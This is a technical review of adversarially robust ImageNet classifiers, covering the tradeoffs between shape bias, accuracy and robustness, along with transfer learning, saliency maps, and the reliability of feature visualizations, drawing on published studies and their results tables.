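In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) collected 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how other researchers had trained them, and ran the same tests on all of them. Four of these models have accuracies less than a percentage point apart but differ widely on the other tests. The attack in the last column is PGD with an L-infinity budget of only 0.5/255.

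| Training | Validation accuracy | Shape bias | Corrupted images | Sketches | Under a weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2% | 0.21 | 41.1% | 24.1% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 0.05 | 75.6% | 0.24 | 41.7% | 24.7% | 46.9% |
| Two augmentation methods combined (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 75.8% | 0.52 | 59.5% | 32.6% | 40.4% |
| Learning without labels, then a classifier on top (DINO) | 75.3% | 0.18 | 39.6% | 18.8% | 13.3% |

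The adversarially trained network barely differs from the original except under attack, where it is right more than twice as often. The augmented network outperforms the original on every test after the first. Another network in the collection kept its convolution filters at random values while training adjusted how it combined them, and it still reached 74.8% accuracy.

Across all 48 networks, a stronger, more humanlike shape bias went with lower accuracy on ordinary test images. Gavrikov and Keuper describe the relation as strongly negative, with no significant outliers. The most accurate network, at 80.3%, had a shape bias of 0.17, while the network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet had the strongest shape bias and one of the lowest accuracies.

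The negative relation between shape bias and accuracy is less general than it sounds. Fifteen of the 48 networks belong to one series in which the adversarial budget rises step by step, lowering accuracy and raising shape bias. At an L-infinity budget of 2/255, for example, accuracy was 69.1% and shape bias 0.54. The network with combined augmentation had nearly the same shape bias, 0.52, but was almost seven percentage points more accurate, so a higher shape bias doesn't have to lower accuracy that much. Gavrikov and Keuper say that they have not shown causation.

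Validation accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with performance on their other test sets, excluding stylized images and attacks. When networks differ by 10 or 20 points in accuracy, the more accurate one will usually do better on new photographs and sketches too. But accuracy did not predict performance on stylized images or attacks, the two tests that most directly remove a single kind of signal.

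Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes with 39 augmentations, such as rotating, darkening or warping the images. Several augmentations raised both ordinary accuracy and accuracy on 17 sets of altered images. Warping, for instance, raised ordinary accuracy from 89.1% to 94.9% and accuracy on the altered images from 38.9% to 43.0%. As shape bias increased, accuracy usually rose on sketches, silhouettes and stylized images and fell on noisy or blurred ones.

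The seven ordinary accuracies they list are all multiples of 1/256, and they used batches of 256 images, which suggests that each figure comes from a single batch. The sampling error would then be about two points. Each augmented training set was also twice as large as the original, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

### What a fall in accuracy reveals

Adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy considerably. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives accuracy figures for four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack at the same budget.

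| Network | Type | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% |

These figures come from 1,000 validation images, so each has a sampling error of over a point, and the order of the last two is uncertain. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and standard networks, lists a modified Swin-L at 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. The robust ImageNet networks it covers range from 50% to 84% in clean accuracy and from 26% to 64% in robust accuracy.

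*VanillaBench* compares each robust network with a standard network of the same or a similar architecture, because a comparison with the best standard network of any design would exaggerate the accuracy lost to robustness. It still finds a substantial loss. For the ResNet-50s of Gavrikov and Keuper, training with a perturbation budget of 4/255 lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 63.9%. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a loss of about ten points for XCiT, a vision transformer that reached 80.4% to 82.7% with standard training, depending on its size.

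None of these accuracy losses shows which features a network stopped using. Suppose each cat or dog image had three independent cues, each correct 90% of the time. A network that takes a majority vote among them classifies 97.2% of images correctly. If adversarial training makes it ignore one cue, its accuracy falls to 90% at best, a drop of 7.2 points, whether the missing cue is an invisible pixel pattern, fur, or an outline too faint to survive the attack.

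A fall in validation accuracy might not mean that the network has lost a feature. The network may still encode the feature but give it less weight, or it may have overfitted to the attacked training images, as the late layers did in the experiments of Cianfarani and colleagues. The fall is also a net figure. A robust network that is 12 points less accurate than the standard network may have lost 12 points' worth of correct answers, or lost 18 and gained 6 that the standard network got wrong.

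Adversarial training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) reports that training with a budget of 0.5/255 raised clean accuracy for transformers and for MLP-Mixers, which combine image patches without convolution or attention, but lowered it for convolutional networks. Neither a rise nor a fall in accuracy shows how many fragile features a network lost.

### Less accurate networks that transfer better

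Researchers often reuse an ImageNet network for another task. The method that takes the least computation is fixed-feature transfer, in which they freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on its final representation of the new images. More accurate ImageNet networks generally transfer better, so one would expect robust networks, which are usually less accurate, to do worse.

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested this on 12 datasets and found that robust networks matched or beat standard ones. A selection of the fixed-feature results:

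| New dataset | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% |
| Pets | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| Textures | 70.3% | 70.4% |

Letting all the weights adapt to the new task narrowed the gaps, to 98.7% against 97.7% on CIFAR-10. In one architecture, adversarial training with an L2 budget of 3 cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy after this full adaptation from 96.1% to 97.3%. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) had already found that a robust ImageNet network was a good starting point for CIFAR classifiers, especially with few training images per class.

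Accuracy still predicts transfer when robustness is held constant. Among six architectures adversarially trained with the same perturbation budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10, and the correlation was even stronger than among standard networks. Salman and colleagues infer that accuracy and robustness each improve transfer independently, and that accuracy alone does not fully measure feature quality.

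The robust networks had one advantage in the comparison because Salman and colleagues picked the best of several perturbation budgets for each dataset. Measuring the final accuracy with fresh random seeds limited this advantage. The selection could explain differences of a tenth of a point, as on textures, but not the 21 points on CIFAR-100.

The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues attribute this to how fine the distinguishing details are. If the brightness of a single pixel determines the label, and the difference in brightness is smaller than the adversarial budget, a robust network has learned to ignore it. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so enlarging them to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a patch about seven pixels wide. When the researchers shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32×32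 and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with the budget in much the same way across datasets.

The big gains on CIFAR may therefore be due less to the general quality of robust features than to standard networks' heavy reliance on fine detail, which the enlarged images almost completely lack. The robust network's large advantage on Zhang and Zhu's low-frequency images is consistent with this explanation. The smaller gain on aircraft photographs is harder to explain this way.

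### Measurements that tell networks apart

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of test that go beyond average accuracy. A stratified test reports accuracy separately for groups of images, such as classes or skin types. A shifted test uses images that differ from the training images in a known way, such as added noise. A contrastive test changes one thing in each image and checks whether the network's answer changes. Replacing the fur in the two-cue example is a contrastive test, the only kind of the three that ties a network's answers directly to a particular cue.

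The table lists these tests and other ways to compare two ImageNet networks. The natural unit of compute is one pass over the 50,000 validation images, since measuring accuracy takes one pass.

| Measurement | What it can show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images on which two networks disagree | That equally accurate networks differ | One validation pass each, no new labels |
| Accuracy by class | Where they differ | Many trained copies, because 50 images per class leave an error of about six points |
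| Accuracy on corrupted images | Sensitivity to noise, blur and similar changes | 95 validation passes for 19 corruptions at five strengths |
| Accuracy under a 40-step attack | Reliance on signals that small perturbations can reverse | 40 gradient computations per image |
| Images with one cue replaced or removed | Reliance on that cue | Little computation, but people have to make the images and check that the other cues survive |
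| Linear classifiers for new tasks | What the final layer encodes | Labelled images and a round of training for every task |
| Layer similarity (CKA) | Whether hidden layers group images alike | Ten passes in small batches, or a great deal of memory |
| Images optimised to make two networks disagree | Differences that nobody thought to look for | Up to 11,000 generated images per search |

The obvious way to compute CKA is to store every activation for every image. The first layer of a ResNet-50 puts out about 800,000 numbers per image, or about 160 gigabytes for the validation set. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by averaging over batches of 256 images. They also found that in very wide or deep networks, large blocks of layers differ greatly between two training runs of the same design. Low similarity between a standard and a robust network is therefore hard to interpret without also comparing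 two standard networks trained with different seeds. Disagreement needs the same baseline, because 16% is normal between ResNet-50s that differ only in their seeds. Each baseline requires at least one more full training run.

Most of the tests in the table only find differences that someone has thought to test for. Reznik and colleagues avoided this limitation by searching the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one robust network assigned to one class and a second network to another, such as a lion and a race car. They ran 2,688 searches across six pairs of networks, plus a few more to fill gaps, and collected 1,008 such images. The pairs included ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, whose clean accuracies are within a point of each other. The search uses only the networks' output probabilities, so it also works on a classifier whose weights are secret. But it doesn't identify the feature responsible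 for a disagreement, which would still require a contrastive test on the resulting images.

Input gradients and feature visualizations take far less computation than any such search, but researchers have altered both without changing a network's accuracy.

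## Input gradients and saliency maps of robust networks

A saliency map is a picture of how much each pixel of an image affects a network's output. The simplest kind shows the input gradient, which has three numbers per pixel, so the researcher has to choose how to combine them. For example, if a pixel's gradient is 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue, taking the largest absolute value gives 0.05, while adding the three gives −0.02. The researcher also has to choose a brightness scale and whether to differentiate the loss or a class's logit.

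Other saliency methods process the gradient further. Integrated gradients averages it along a path from a blank image to the photograph. SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the photograph, which gives the gradient of a smoothed classifier.

### What the maps look like

Tsipras and colleagues compared the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the objects. Training against small perturbations was enough to produce this effect. For Restricted ImageNet, the L-infinity limit was 0.005, slightly more than one of the 255 colour steps.

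They judged the maps by eye and described the experiments as exploratory. For the colour images, they clipped values to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. This makes patterns visible but hides the size of the gradients, so two maps can look equally bright even if one network is a hundred times more sensitive than the other.

The norm used to limit the attacker's perturbation also affects the maps. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, found that L-infinity training gave sparse, broken-up maps and L2 training gave smoother, less sparse ones. A rough calculation shows why. For a small budget $\varepsilon$, an L-infinity attacker can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and an L2 attacker by about $\varepsilon$ times the gradient's length.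 For example, two gradients can both have length 1, with one concentrated on a single colour value and the other spread evenly over 100 values of 0.1 each. The L2 attacker does equal damage in both cases, but the L-infinity attacker does ten times as much when the gradient is spread out. L-infinity training therefore favours gradients concentrated on few pixels.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* that training a ReLU network with one hidden layer selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that keeps both the average sum of absolute input-gradient values and the network's complexity low. This holds in the limit where the training set and the network grow and the perturbation budget shrinks to zero. The training objective in the proof matches adversarial training exactly only for certain losses,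 and the result does not directly cover deep networks or large budgets.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 for an even map and close to 1 when a few pixels dominate. L-infinity adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on Imagenette. The Imagenette network was barely robust, with 12.2% accuracy under attack, so it is a poor test of how robustness affects saliency maps.

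### The Gaussian explanation

Ilyas and colleagues explained the clearer gradients with their model of two normally distributed classes. The best classifier in this model weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance. These weights are also the classifier's input gradient, so it points along $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ for every image, where $\mu$ is the class mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Dividing by the variances turns the gradient away from $\mu$, the direction from one class to the other.

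The variance formula given earlier for robust training in effect blends the covariance with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, as the L2 attacker does. The term $1/\lambda$ sets how much they are blended. Suppose the mean is (1, 0.2), the variances are 1 and 0.01, and $1/\lambda$ is 0.25. The first variance becomes 0.5 + 0.25 + √0.5, or about 1.457, and the second becomes 0.005 + 0.25 + √0.002525, or about 0.305.

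| | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Variances used | 1 and 0.01 | 1.457 and 0.305 |
| Gradient (mean divided by variance) | (1, 20) | (0.69, 0.66) |
| Angle between gradient and mean | 76° | 32° |
| Clean accuracy | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy under an L2 perturbation of 0.3 | 33% | 78% |

The robust classifier's gradient points much more directly from one class to the other, so following it would make an example of one class resemble the other. Both gradients accurately describe their classifiers, and they differ because the classifiers differ. The standard classifier relies heavily on the second direction, which does predict the label, and ignoring that direction would reduce accuracy.

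Ilyas and colleagues proved a worst-case result about gradients: the largest angle that any choice of mean could produce is smaller for the robust classifier. With the variances above, this angle falls from about 79° to 41°. The model also has only one gradient for all images, so it can't explain why a robust network's map follows the edges of the particular dog in a photograph.

### Robustness to changes that leave the set of natural images

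Srinivas and colleagues proposed a different explanation. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so they lie on or near a surface, called a manifold, with many fewer dimensions than pixel space. Turning a cat's head moves its photograph along the manifold, whereas adding random speckle moves it off. They claim that a network has perceptually aligned gradients when off-manifold changes affect it much less than on-manifold ones.

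For very small noise, a classifier is much less sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise in all directions exactly when its gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold. Noise $u$ changes the output $f$ by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, and the average square of that change is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. For off-manifold noise, only the off-manifold part of the gradient counts. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 away from it, off-manifold noise causes 16/25, or 64%, of the average squared change. If training shrinks the off-manifold part to 1, the share falls to 10%.

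The theorem is therefore close to a restatement, and the explanation depends on whether robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity in particular. Robustness objectives penalise sensitivity equally in every direction. But the training images lie on the manifold, so the network needs some sensitivity along it to tell the classes apart, whereas it can lose off-manifold sensitivity without raising its loss on those images. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove this rigorously.

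They add that an ideal classifier ignores even some on-manifold changes. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, the background varies naturally but carries no information about the label, so the ideal classifier's gradient is zero there. To test this, they added a letter "A" to MNIST images as a distractor. Noise on the digit affected both the standard and the robust network more than noise on the letter did, but the ratio was far larger for the robust network.

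ResNet-18s were trained on CIFAR-10 with several robustness methods at many strengths. The manifold was estimated with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. As robustness training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily, while on-manifold sensitivity at first hardly changed. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply with it.

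One study measured alignment by comparing each input gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model, trained to generate images, would change the picture to make it more typical. Similarity peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined, so more robustness does not always give clearer gradients. The comparison is indirect because it uses another network, AlexNet, to measure how similar two gradient pictures look.

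The manifold estimate is a bigger weakness. An autoencoder with a short code probably discards the faint patterns that standard networks exploit, in which case they would count as off-manifold. Ilyas and colleagues showed in their fixed-target experiment that such patterns occur in real photographs and predict their labels. Some of the sensitivity that looks useless in the CIFAR-10 measurements may therefore have been useful.

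The two accounts mainly disagree about whether robust training removes sensitivity to directions that carry information about the label. In the Gaussian model it does, while in the off-manifold account it first removes sensitivity to directions that carry none. The accounts are hard to tell apart in practice, because a direction in which the data has a variance of 0.01 is almost off the manifold. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on the off-manifold account when it uses adversarially trained networks to alter an image until a classifier changes its answer.

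### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether aligned gradients can produce robustness, rather than only resulting from it. They trained only on unperturbed images and added to the usual loss a penalty on the angle between each class score's input gradient and a target gradient. The penalty does not limit the gradient's length.

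Nobody knows the correct target gradients, so several substitutes were tested. The simplest pointed from the training image to one arbitrarily chosen image of the class. Another pointed to the average of all the class's images. The most principled came from a diffusion model, by subtracting the direction that makes an image more typical in general from the direction that makes it more typical of the class. The table shows results for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

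| Training | Clean accuracy | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

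All the gradient-trained networks became considerably robust, though adversarial training did better against the attack it was designed for. On a vision transformer trained from scratch, training with diffusion gradients gave higher clean accuracy than L2 adversarial training (85.8% against 72.8%) and higher accuracy at the L2 budget (61.0% against 43.0%). A heavier penalty made the gradients look more aligned and the network more robust.

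It is less clear that the perceptual quality of the gradients caused the robustness. Training the gradients to point towards one arbitrary photograph per class gave 46.6% robust accuracy, even though that direction only crudely captures what makes an image look more like a frog, for example. A network that matched these one-image targets exactly, in length as well as direction, would pick the class whose reference image is nearest in pixel space. Its decision boundaries would be flat, without the fine unevenness that attacks exploit. The trained network is far more accurate than that rule would be, so it follows the targets only loosely, but a pull towards smoother boundaries could explain much of the gain. Ganz and colleagues also had no numerical measure of alignment and judged it by looking at images changed to raise a class score.

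Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, obtained robust classifiers by training for stable saliency maps. Their argument applies to maps whose values add up to the class score. If an attack changes the answer from "cat" to "dog", the dog score must overtake the cat score, so the two classes' maps must together change by at least the original gap between the scores (3, if the scores were 5 and 2). Limiting the change in the maps therefore limits the attack, whether or not the maps look meaningful to people.

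Aligned gradients also have practical uses. In *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) train a classifier with both adversarial training and a gradient-alignment penalty, then follow its gradient to correct images while a generative model is producing them.

### Is a clearer map a more accurate one?

A saliency map can look convincing without reflecting how the network makes its decision. Kim, Seo and Jeon cite deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two older methods that produce sharp maps largely by recovering parts of the input image, regardless of what the network decides.

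They therefore tested maps by deleting pixels. For each of many CIFAR-10 networks, they ranked the pixels of every image by the network's loss gradient and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with a constant value. They then trained new networks on the altered images. If the ranking is good, this deletes the pixels that matter most, so the new networks should do worse than after random deletion. They also tried deleting the lowest-ranked pixels, which should do little harm if the ranking is good.

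Scores on both tests rose with the strength of the attack used in training, except for the plain gradients of L2-trained networks on the companion test. Scores fell almost steadily as clean accuracy rose. Kim, Seo and Jeon conclude that adversarial training makes gradients better reflect a network's internal representation.

The tests don't quite support that conclusion, because the accuracy figures come from the new networks. If a map marks the dog in every photograph, deleting the marked pixels will lower a new network's accuracy even if the original network relied on the grass. The tests measure whether a map finds pixels that are informative about the label, which is a property of the images and not of the original network. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the label, for instance when it follows the animal's outline.

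Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made saliency maps steadier when they added noise to the image, but worsened a score that divides the change in the map by the change in the network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, this score rose from 2.33 to 2.55 (lower is better). A robust network's outputs change less, so the score can worsen even if the map is no less steady. Adding a layer that blurs the hidden activations improved the score, and 65 study participants rated the resulting maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. People could still give a high rating to a map that misrepresents the network, because such ratings measure how persuasive a map is.

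Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on patterns people cannot make out, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. If so, the noisy saliency map of a standard network may be partly right, and cleaning it up after training would hide features the network uses. Robust training instead changes the features themselves.

### Changing the map without changing the classifier

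Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that a classifier's logit gradients can be changed arbitrarily without changing its predictions. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number varies with the image. For example, adding ten times the brightness of the top-left pixel to every logit leaves the probabilities, loss and accuracy the same for every possible image, but puts a bright spot in the corner of every logit's saliency map. Any other differentiable function of the image could be added instead, so a researcher can make the map show any pattern.

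Robust accuracy doesn't change either, because the probabilities are also the same for every perturbed image. A robust network's logit maps are therefore as easy to manipulate as a standard network's.

The exact result does not apply to loss gradients, because adding the same number to all logits leaves them unchanged. But Srinivas and Fleuret give a weaker version for them. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 to the loss changes it by at most 0.001 anywhere, but the ripple's slope can be arbitrarily steep if it repeats rapidly enough across pixel space. Two classifiers can therefore have almost identical losses and completely different loss gradients. Nothing in ordinary training particularly favors such a ripple, but a low loss does not rule it out.

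These are theoretical constructions, but trained networks can behave the same way. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) includes networks trained with an extra loss term that pushed the input gradients towards a meaningless block of pixels in the top-left corner. These networks classified images as accurately as ordinarily trained ones. The maps from SmoothGrad and from Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's channels by their gradients, also became uninterpretable, although the extra term targeted only the plain input gradients.

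### Comparing two networks by their maps

Two classifiers can use the same features and have different logit maps, so a difference between a standard and a robust network's logit maps is not by itself evidence of different features. Using the gradient of the loss, or of the difference between two logits, easily avoids part of this problem, because adding the same function to every logit does not change either gradient.

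Loss gradients shrink as a network becomes more confident. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999, its loss gradient is 0.0001 times the average difference between the other classes' logit gradients and the correct one's. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that random noise from training can then easily dominate the map. Rescaling the map to full brightness would make that noise look meaningful. A comparison between a very confident standard network and a less confident robust one should therefore show the gradients on a common scale, or use images on which the two are about equally confident.

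Unless the classifier is linear, as in the Gaussian example, even an accurate gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the input. Checking a map means changing the pixels it marks and measuring how the same network responds. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy, since a shift in the logits could alter any score based on them.

Their own results show that this check needs care too. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, some with a penalty on the length of the input gradient, and used each network's gradients to pick the pixels whose removal would hurt an ordinary ResNet-18 least. The penalised network's gradients worked better for this than the ordinary network's own. So a map can score well on a network it did not come from, because it marks where the object is.

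## Feature visualization and single units in robust networks

A saliency map describes how a network responds to one image. To learn what a single unit responds to in general, researchers use the network to synthesize images. These images are much clearer for robust networks than for standard ones, but even a clear image can be a poor predictor of how the unit responds to photographs.

### Two ways to synthesize an image

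Feature visualization by gradient ascent picks one unit $i$ and repeatedly changes a starting image $x_0$ in whatever direction raises that unit's activation. Inversion, which Ilyas and colleagues used to build their robustified images, looks for an image whose final representation matches that of a target image. If $R(x)$ is the representation (2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50), the two searches are

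$$\max_{\delta}\; R(x_0+\delta)_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\delta}\; \lVert R(x_0+\delta)-R(x_{\text{target}})\rVert_2$$

On a standard network, gradient ascent tends to produce noise because it changes the image most in the directions that raise the activation fastest. Suppose a step of L2 length 1 raises a unit's activation by 1 along a visible stripe pattern and by 5 along a faint speckle. Twenty steps of that length along the gradient move the image 19.6 towards the speckle and 3.9 towards the stripes. The resulting picture is mostly speckle, although the unit also detects stripes.

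Inversion also cannot identify a unique image, because the 2,048 numbers in a representation do not determine an image's 150,528 colour values. The search tends to stop at a matching image near its starting point, so on a standard network a photograph of a dog can acquire the representation of a bird photograph and still look like the dog.

The usual remedy for speckle in feature visualizations is to constrain the search, for example by randomly shifting and rotating the image between steps. Speckle has to line up with the unit's filters, so a small shift greatly weakens the unit's response to it, while the response to broad stripes changes little. But the constraint would hide the speckle even if the unit responded to it five times as strongly as to the stripes, so the viewer can't tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the constraint.

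### What robust networks produce without constraints

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, ran both searches on ResNet-50s adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, without such constraints. They did limit the L2 distance from the starting image to 1,000, but two images of this size can differ by at most 388, so the limit had no effect.

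Gradient ascent on a robust unit gave recognisable patterns such as stripes or red limbs. A unit gave the same kind of pattern whether the search began from a photograph or from noise, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Stopping the search early added the pattern to a photograph and left the rest intact. Gradient ascent on standard networks often gave images that looked like the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. Even with random shifts and rotations, a standard VGG-16 gave less recognisable images than the robust network did without them.

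Inversion also worked on the robust networks. Images with matching representations looked alike, even when the target came from a class outside the training data or was a kaleidoscope pattern. Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the image could move from its starting point. A small change was enough to come close to the target representation on the standard network, but the robust network required a change much larger than the perturbation budget of 3 used in training.

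These results fit the stripe example. If adversarial training cut the unit's response to the speckle from 5 to 0.2, the same 20 steps would move the image 19.6 towards the stripes and 3.9 towards the speckle. The clearer picture would accurately show what the unit responds to after adversarial training, but not what a standard network's unit responds to. The robust ImageNet network was also less accurate than the standard one, at 57.9% against 76.1%. Engstrom and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not test whether they helped people predict what a unit would do.

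### Whether people learn more from the images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran that test on nine networks, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50. For each unit, a participant saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

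The reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images. Zimmermann and colleagues made the synthetic images with an established method, tuned separately for each unit. Each synthetic image had to activate its unit at least as strongly as any ImageNet photograph. The researchers sampled 84 units per network and collected 30 answers per unit. Of more than 130,000 answers, 76,000 passed their quality checks.

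With synthetic images, participants did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard ResNet-50. They also did better on it than on every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet, for which most visualization recipes had been developed. The two vision transformers were left out because no generally accepted recipe exists for them. Photographs helped participants far more than synthetic images for every network, including the robust one. With photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time, and most differences between networks were not significant.

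The 80% figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among the most and least activating in ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a harder version on two networks, the standard ResNet-50 and one trained on images with captions. When they drew the new photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the extreme, accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic images. They did not test the robust network this way, so its advantage may be limited to extreme cases.

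The task probably favours photographs over synthetic images. The reference photographs and the strongly activating test photograph both come from the top of the same ranking, so they often show the same kind of object. If a unit detects feathers, its top photographs mostly show birds, and a participant can match birds to birds without realising that the feathers matter. A synthetic image might show only feathers, which is more precise but less useful for the match. The experiment is therefore a better measure of how well people can predict a unit's strongest responses than of whether they have identified the cause.

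Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with existing human answers. According to the project's web page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score reproduces the human ranking of the networks. The workshop paper of the same name reports a further experiment with people that supported the score's predictions. Because the score agrees with human answers, it makes large comparisons possible, but it probably also favors units that are easy to match, as the human task does.

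*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study features of six vision transformers rather than single units. It asked people to predict where in a new image each feature would be active, or to describe the feature, and analyzed 13,400 answers from 377 participants. Four large general-purpose networks were consistently less interpretable than ordinary supervised networks of the same size, and interpretability did not correlate with performance on any task examined. None of the six networks was adversarially trained, so the study extends the finding about scale but not the one about robustness.

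### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered units' visualizations in two ways while leaving their responses to photographs almost unchanged. Researchers can similarly alter a logit gradient without changing the predictions.

The first adds a small "fooling circuit" to a trained network. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. A separate classifier $E$ outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. A new unit $A$ combines them with a large constant $k$:

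$$A = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1-E)\big)$$

With $k = 100$, a feather response of $F = 8$ and a doughnut response of $D = 2$, the first term is zero for a photograph and $A$ is 8. For a synthetic image, the second term is zero and $A$ is 2. Gradient ascent starts from noise, so $E$ stays at 0 throughout the search and the visualization shows a doughnut, even though the unit responds only to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the doughnut unit with a fixed pattern to make a unit's visualization show the Mona Lisa.

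The second method uses "silent units". Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit that is zero at the activation levels photographs produce and outweighs the unit's original response at higher levels. Gradient ascent reaches those higher levels and then mostly optimizes the added term. With this change, all 512 units in one ResNet-50 layer had nearly identical visualizations.

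| Network | Manipulation | ImageNet accuracy before | ImageNet accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GoogLeNet | Fooling circuit on all last-layer units | 69.15% | 68.74% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Silent units in one layer | Not given | Unchanged |
| Robust ResNet-50 (L-infinity budget 4/255) | Silent units in one layer | 63.92% | 63.78% |

Robust networks were only slightly harder to manipulate. In the robust ResNet-50, photographs and synthetic images activated units to more similar degrees, and a few photographs activated some units more strongly than the synthetic images did. Geirhos and colleagues therefore had to let the added term switch on at the 99th percentile of the photographs' activations, which reduced the number of correct answers by a net 70 out of 50,000. They tested only one part of the fooling circuit on the robust network, the classifier that separates photographs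 from synthetic images. The classifier trained for GoogLeNet was 99.2% accurate on the robust network's images without any changes, so the full circuit should work there too.

Such a network would not arise by accident, but a company could build one to mislead an auditor. To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unmodified GoogLeNet processes photographs and last-layer visualizations of the same class. They scaled the similarity of activations so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two of different classes scored 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, a cat visualization was about as similar to cat photographs as an airplane photograph was, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

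This is evidence that a visualization can activate the "cat" unit through a different path in the network than images of cats do. The test covered ten randomly chosen classes and one standard network. The narrower gap in activations for robust networks suggests that their visualizations might do better.

### What a maximum can tell

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that one can infer very little about how a unit responds to other images from knowing which images activate it most and least. If activations run from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every image is off by at most 0.5, and for neural networks in general, no method based only on those extremes can guarantee a smaller error.

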